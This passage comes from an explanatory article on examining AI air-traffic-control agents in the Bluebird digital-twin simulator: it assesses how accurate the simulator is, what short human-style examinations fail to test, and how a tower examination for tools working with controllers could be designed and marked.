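The average errors are tiny, and the team checked by hand that the aircraft outside the limits hadn't created or removed a conflict. But the limits are rather generous. If two aircraft were each 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions, their relative position would be off by 5 miles, so the twin could show a legal gap where the college simulator showed a collision. A better test would measure the error in the distance between each pair of aircraft that the exercise is meant to bring into conflict.

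For real traffic, the framework requires the twin's predictions to be more accurate than those of BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance. Pepper and colleagues report that for descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. That is a large improvement, but an error of that size uses up more than half the vertical separation within a minute. Beating BADA therefore doesn't establish that the twin is accurate enough for examining an agent. The week of flights used for the comparison also falls within the three months of 2019 that supplied the training data, so the result is weak evidence of the twin's accuracy in other seasons.

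In its simulations of real sectors, the twin can give the same aircraft a different plausible climb or descent each time, which should reveal whether an agent depends on exact forecasts. The college exercises don't include this uncertainty, so Hawk and Falcon took their examination with unusually predictable aircraft. The assessor's insistence on fail-safe instructions partly compensates for this predictability.

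### What a human examination takes for granted

Three half-hour runs provide very little evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation gives an upper limit of two losses an hour (3 / 1.5). The college can still learn a lot from a short test of a trainee, because a trainee who understands why two aircraft are in conflict will usually recognise another conflict even if it looks different. Trainees bring common sense and ordinary perception, which the examination doesn't need to test. A person who has learned to stop a landing because of a van will also stop one for a combine harvester or a child on a bicycle, but a detector trained only on airport vehicles may miss both.

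People's errors are also more familiar. In a Stuff article by a project researcher, a controller recalls that colleagues were nervous about automatic conflict alerts at first but soon learned the few situations in which the alerts were wrong. They could learn these because the errors followed a pattern. If a learned detector fails only when the sun strikes wet paint at a certain angle, its examiners and users may never work out when to doubt it.

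Another gap is that the examination leaves out communication. Agents send instructions to the twin as data, and it accepts several at once. On a real frequency, if each instruction and readback takes ten seconds, the fourth aircraft in a batch waits 30 seconds for its turn. At 480 knots it covers 4 nautical miles in that time, most of the required separation, so a plan that was safe in the examination could be unsafe over the radio.

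A trainee who passes Area Basic isn't ready to control live traffic either, and has to complete more advanced training first. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe a trial planned for 2026 that could be a later stage for software. An agent would receive live data and instruct digital copies of the aircraft, with no connection back to the operations room. No results seem to be public. Even this trial would rely on the simulator, which has to predict everything that happens after the agent turns a digital aircraft off the real one's path.

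These objections limit what a pass would prove, but component tests still can't replace the examination. Learning assurance can show that a model's data and training support its accuracy, but only a test of the whole agent would have revealed that Hawk kept aircraft apart by methods an instructor considers unsafe. The examination also gave Hawk's developers specific faults to correct.

Automated runs can supply some of the missing test hours. The twin simulates a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent loses separation less than once in 10,000 hours would require 30,000 simulated hours without a loss, which would take 25 days at that speed. No instructor could watch all those hours, but the framework includes an automatic check of whether aircraft would stay separated without further instructions. If that check agreed with instructors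 on the runs they had graded, developers could apply the instructors' standard to far more traffic.

### What a tower examination would need

Bluebird's digital twin could not run a tower examination, because its developers have so far planned only simplified models of airports. A tower examination would need a new simulator. It should test the controller and the tool together, since most tower tools advise a person who then acts. The exercises below are illustrative.

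| Element | Exercise | What examiners score | What the simulator must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | A grey van crosses the holding line behind a parked aircraft | Time until the tool marks the van and until the controller acts | How small, faint or hidden distant objects look |
| Radio speech | Two pilots call at once, and one reads back the wrong runway | Whether the tool or the controller catches the error | Accents, noise and overlapping calls |
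| Weather | Fog gradually covers one end of the runway | Whether the tool reports that it can't see, and whether the controller adapts | The effect of fog on each camera and on what pilots report |
| Sensor faults | Radar positions arrive five seconds late | Time to notice, and the safety of the fallback | Faults with and without an alarm |
| Human partner | The tool wrongly reports the runway clear after a long series of correct reports | Whether the controller checks before clearing a landing | A normal workload, including other calls |

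Sensor faults need particular attention because agents often train on clean data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a hypothetical live trial, warns that a radar gap or an outdated flight plan could make an agent's advice unreliable with no obvious sign to the agent or the controller.

Realistic video is probably the hardest part to assure, since a detector may respond differently to computer-generated images than to real ones. Developers could adapt Bluebird's method by filming vans crossing a real holding line, recreating the scenes in the simulator and running the same detector on both. If it found 90% of vans in the films and 99% in the simulator, the examination would be too easy. Instructors could set the limits, as they did for Medway, by asking how large an error would change the exercise. If a van should be 10 metres past the line,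 an error of 2 metres is harmless, but one of 10 metres could remove the intrusion.

Marking is harder with a human partner because the result also depends on how much the controller relies on the tool. Suppose the tool misses 4 of 20 intrusions. A controller who keeps scanning the runway finds all four, so the pair scores 20, while one who has come to rely on the tool finds only one, so the pair scores 17. Examiners would need to record the tool's output separately and test the tool with several controllers, including newly qualified ones. The same controllers should also work comparable exercises without the tool. If they averaged 18 alone and 17 with the tool, it should fail, even if they liked using it.

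Examiners should grade correct reliance on the tool as a separate competency. As in the existing examination, one serious safety error should weigh heavily. A controller who clears an aircraft to land on an occupied runway because the tool showed the runway as empty shouldn't be able to make up for that error with 19 good decisions.

Examiners would also have to vary details they would never vary for a trainee, such as the colour of the van or the angle of the sun. Twelve exercises in 50 variants each would make 600 half-hour runs, or 300 hours. That would take six hours at Bluebird's single-sector speed of 50 times real time, but a tower tool has to process video. At 25 frames a second, it would have to process 1,250 images a second from each camera to run that fast. Developers could save time by first simulating only the few minutes around each event, without a controller. They could then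 use the failures they found as exercises for controllers working with the tool.

A pass should apply to one version of the software at one airport, and each resit should use new exercises so that developers can't tune the tool to the old ones. Providers would also need to check whether the grades predict performance in service. NATS can do this for people, because it used technology from the Bluebird twin to assess trainee applicants in autumn 2025. It expects to learn more about how well that worked once the first group has gone through the college and started operational work (NATS, 2026). For a tower tool, providers could compare its examination results with later records of missed intrusions, false alerts and controllers' responses to them.
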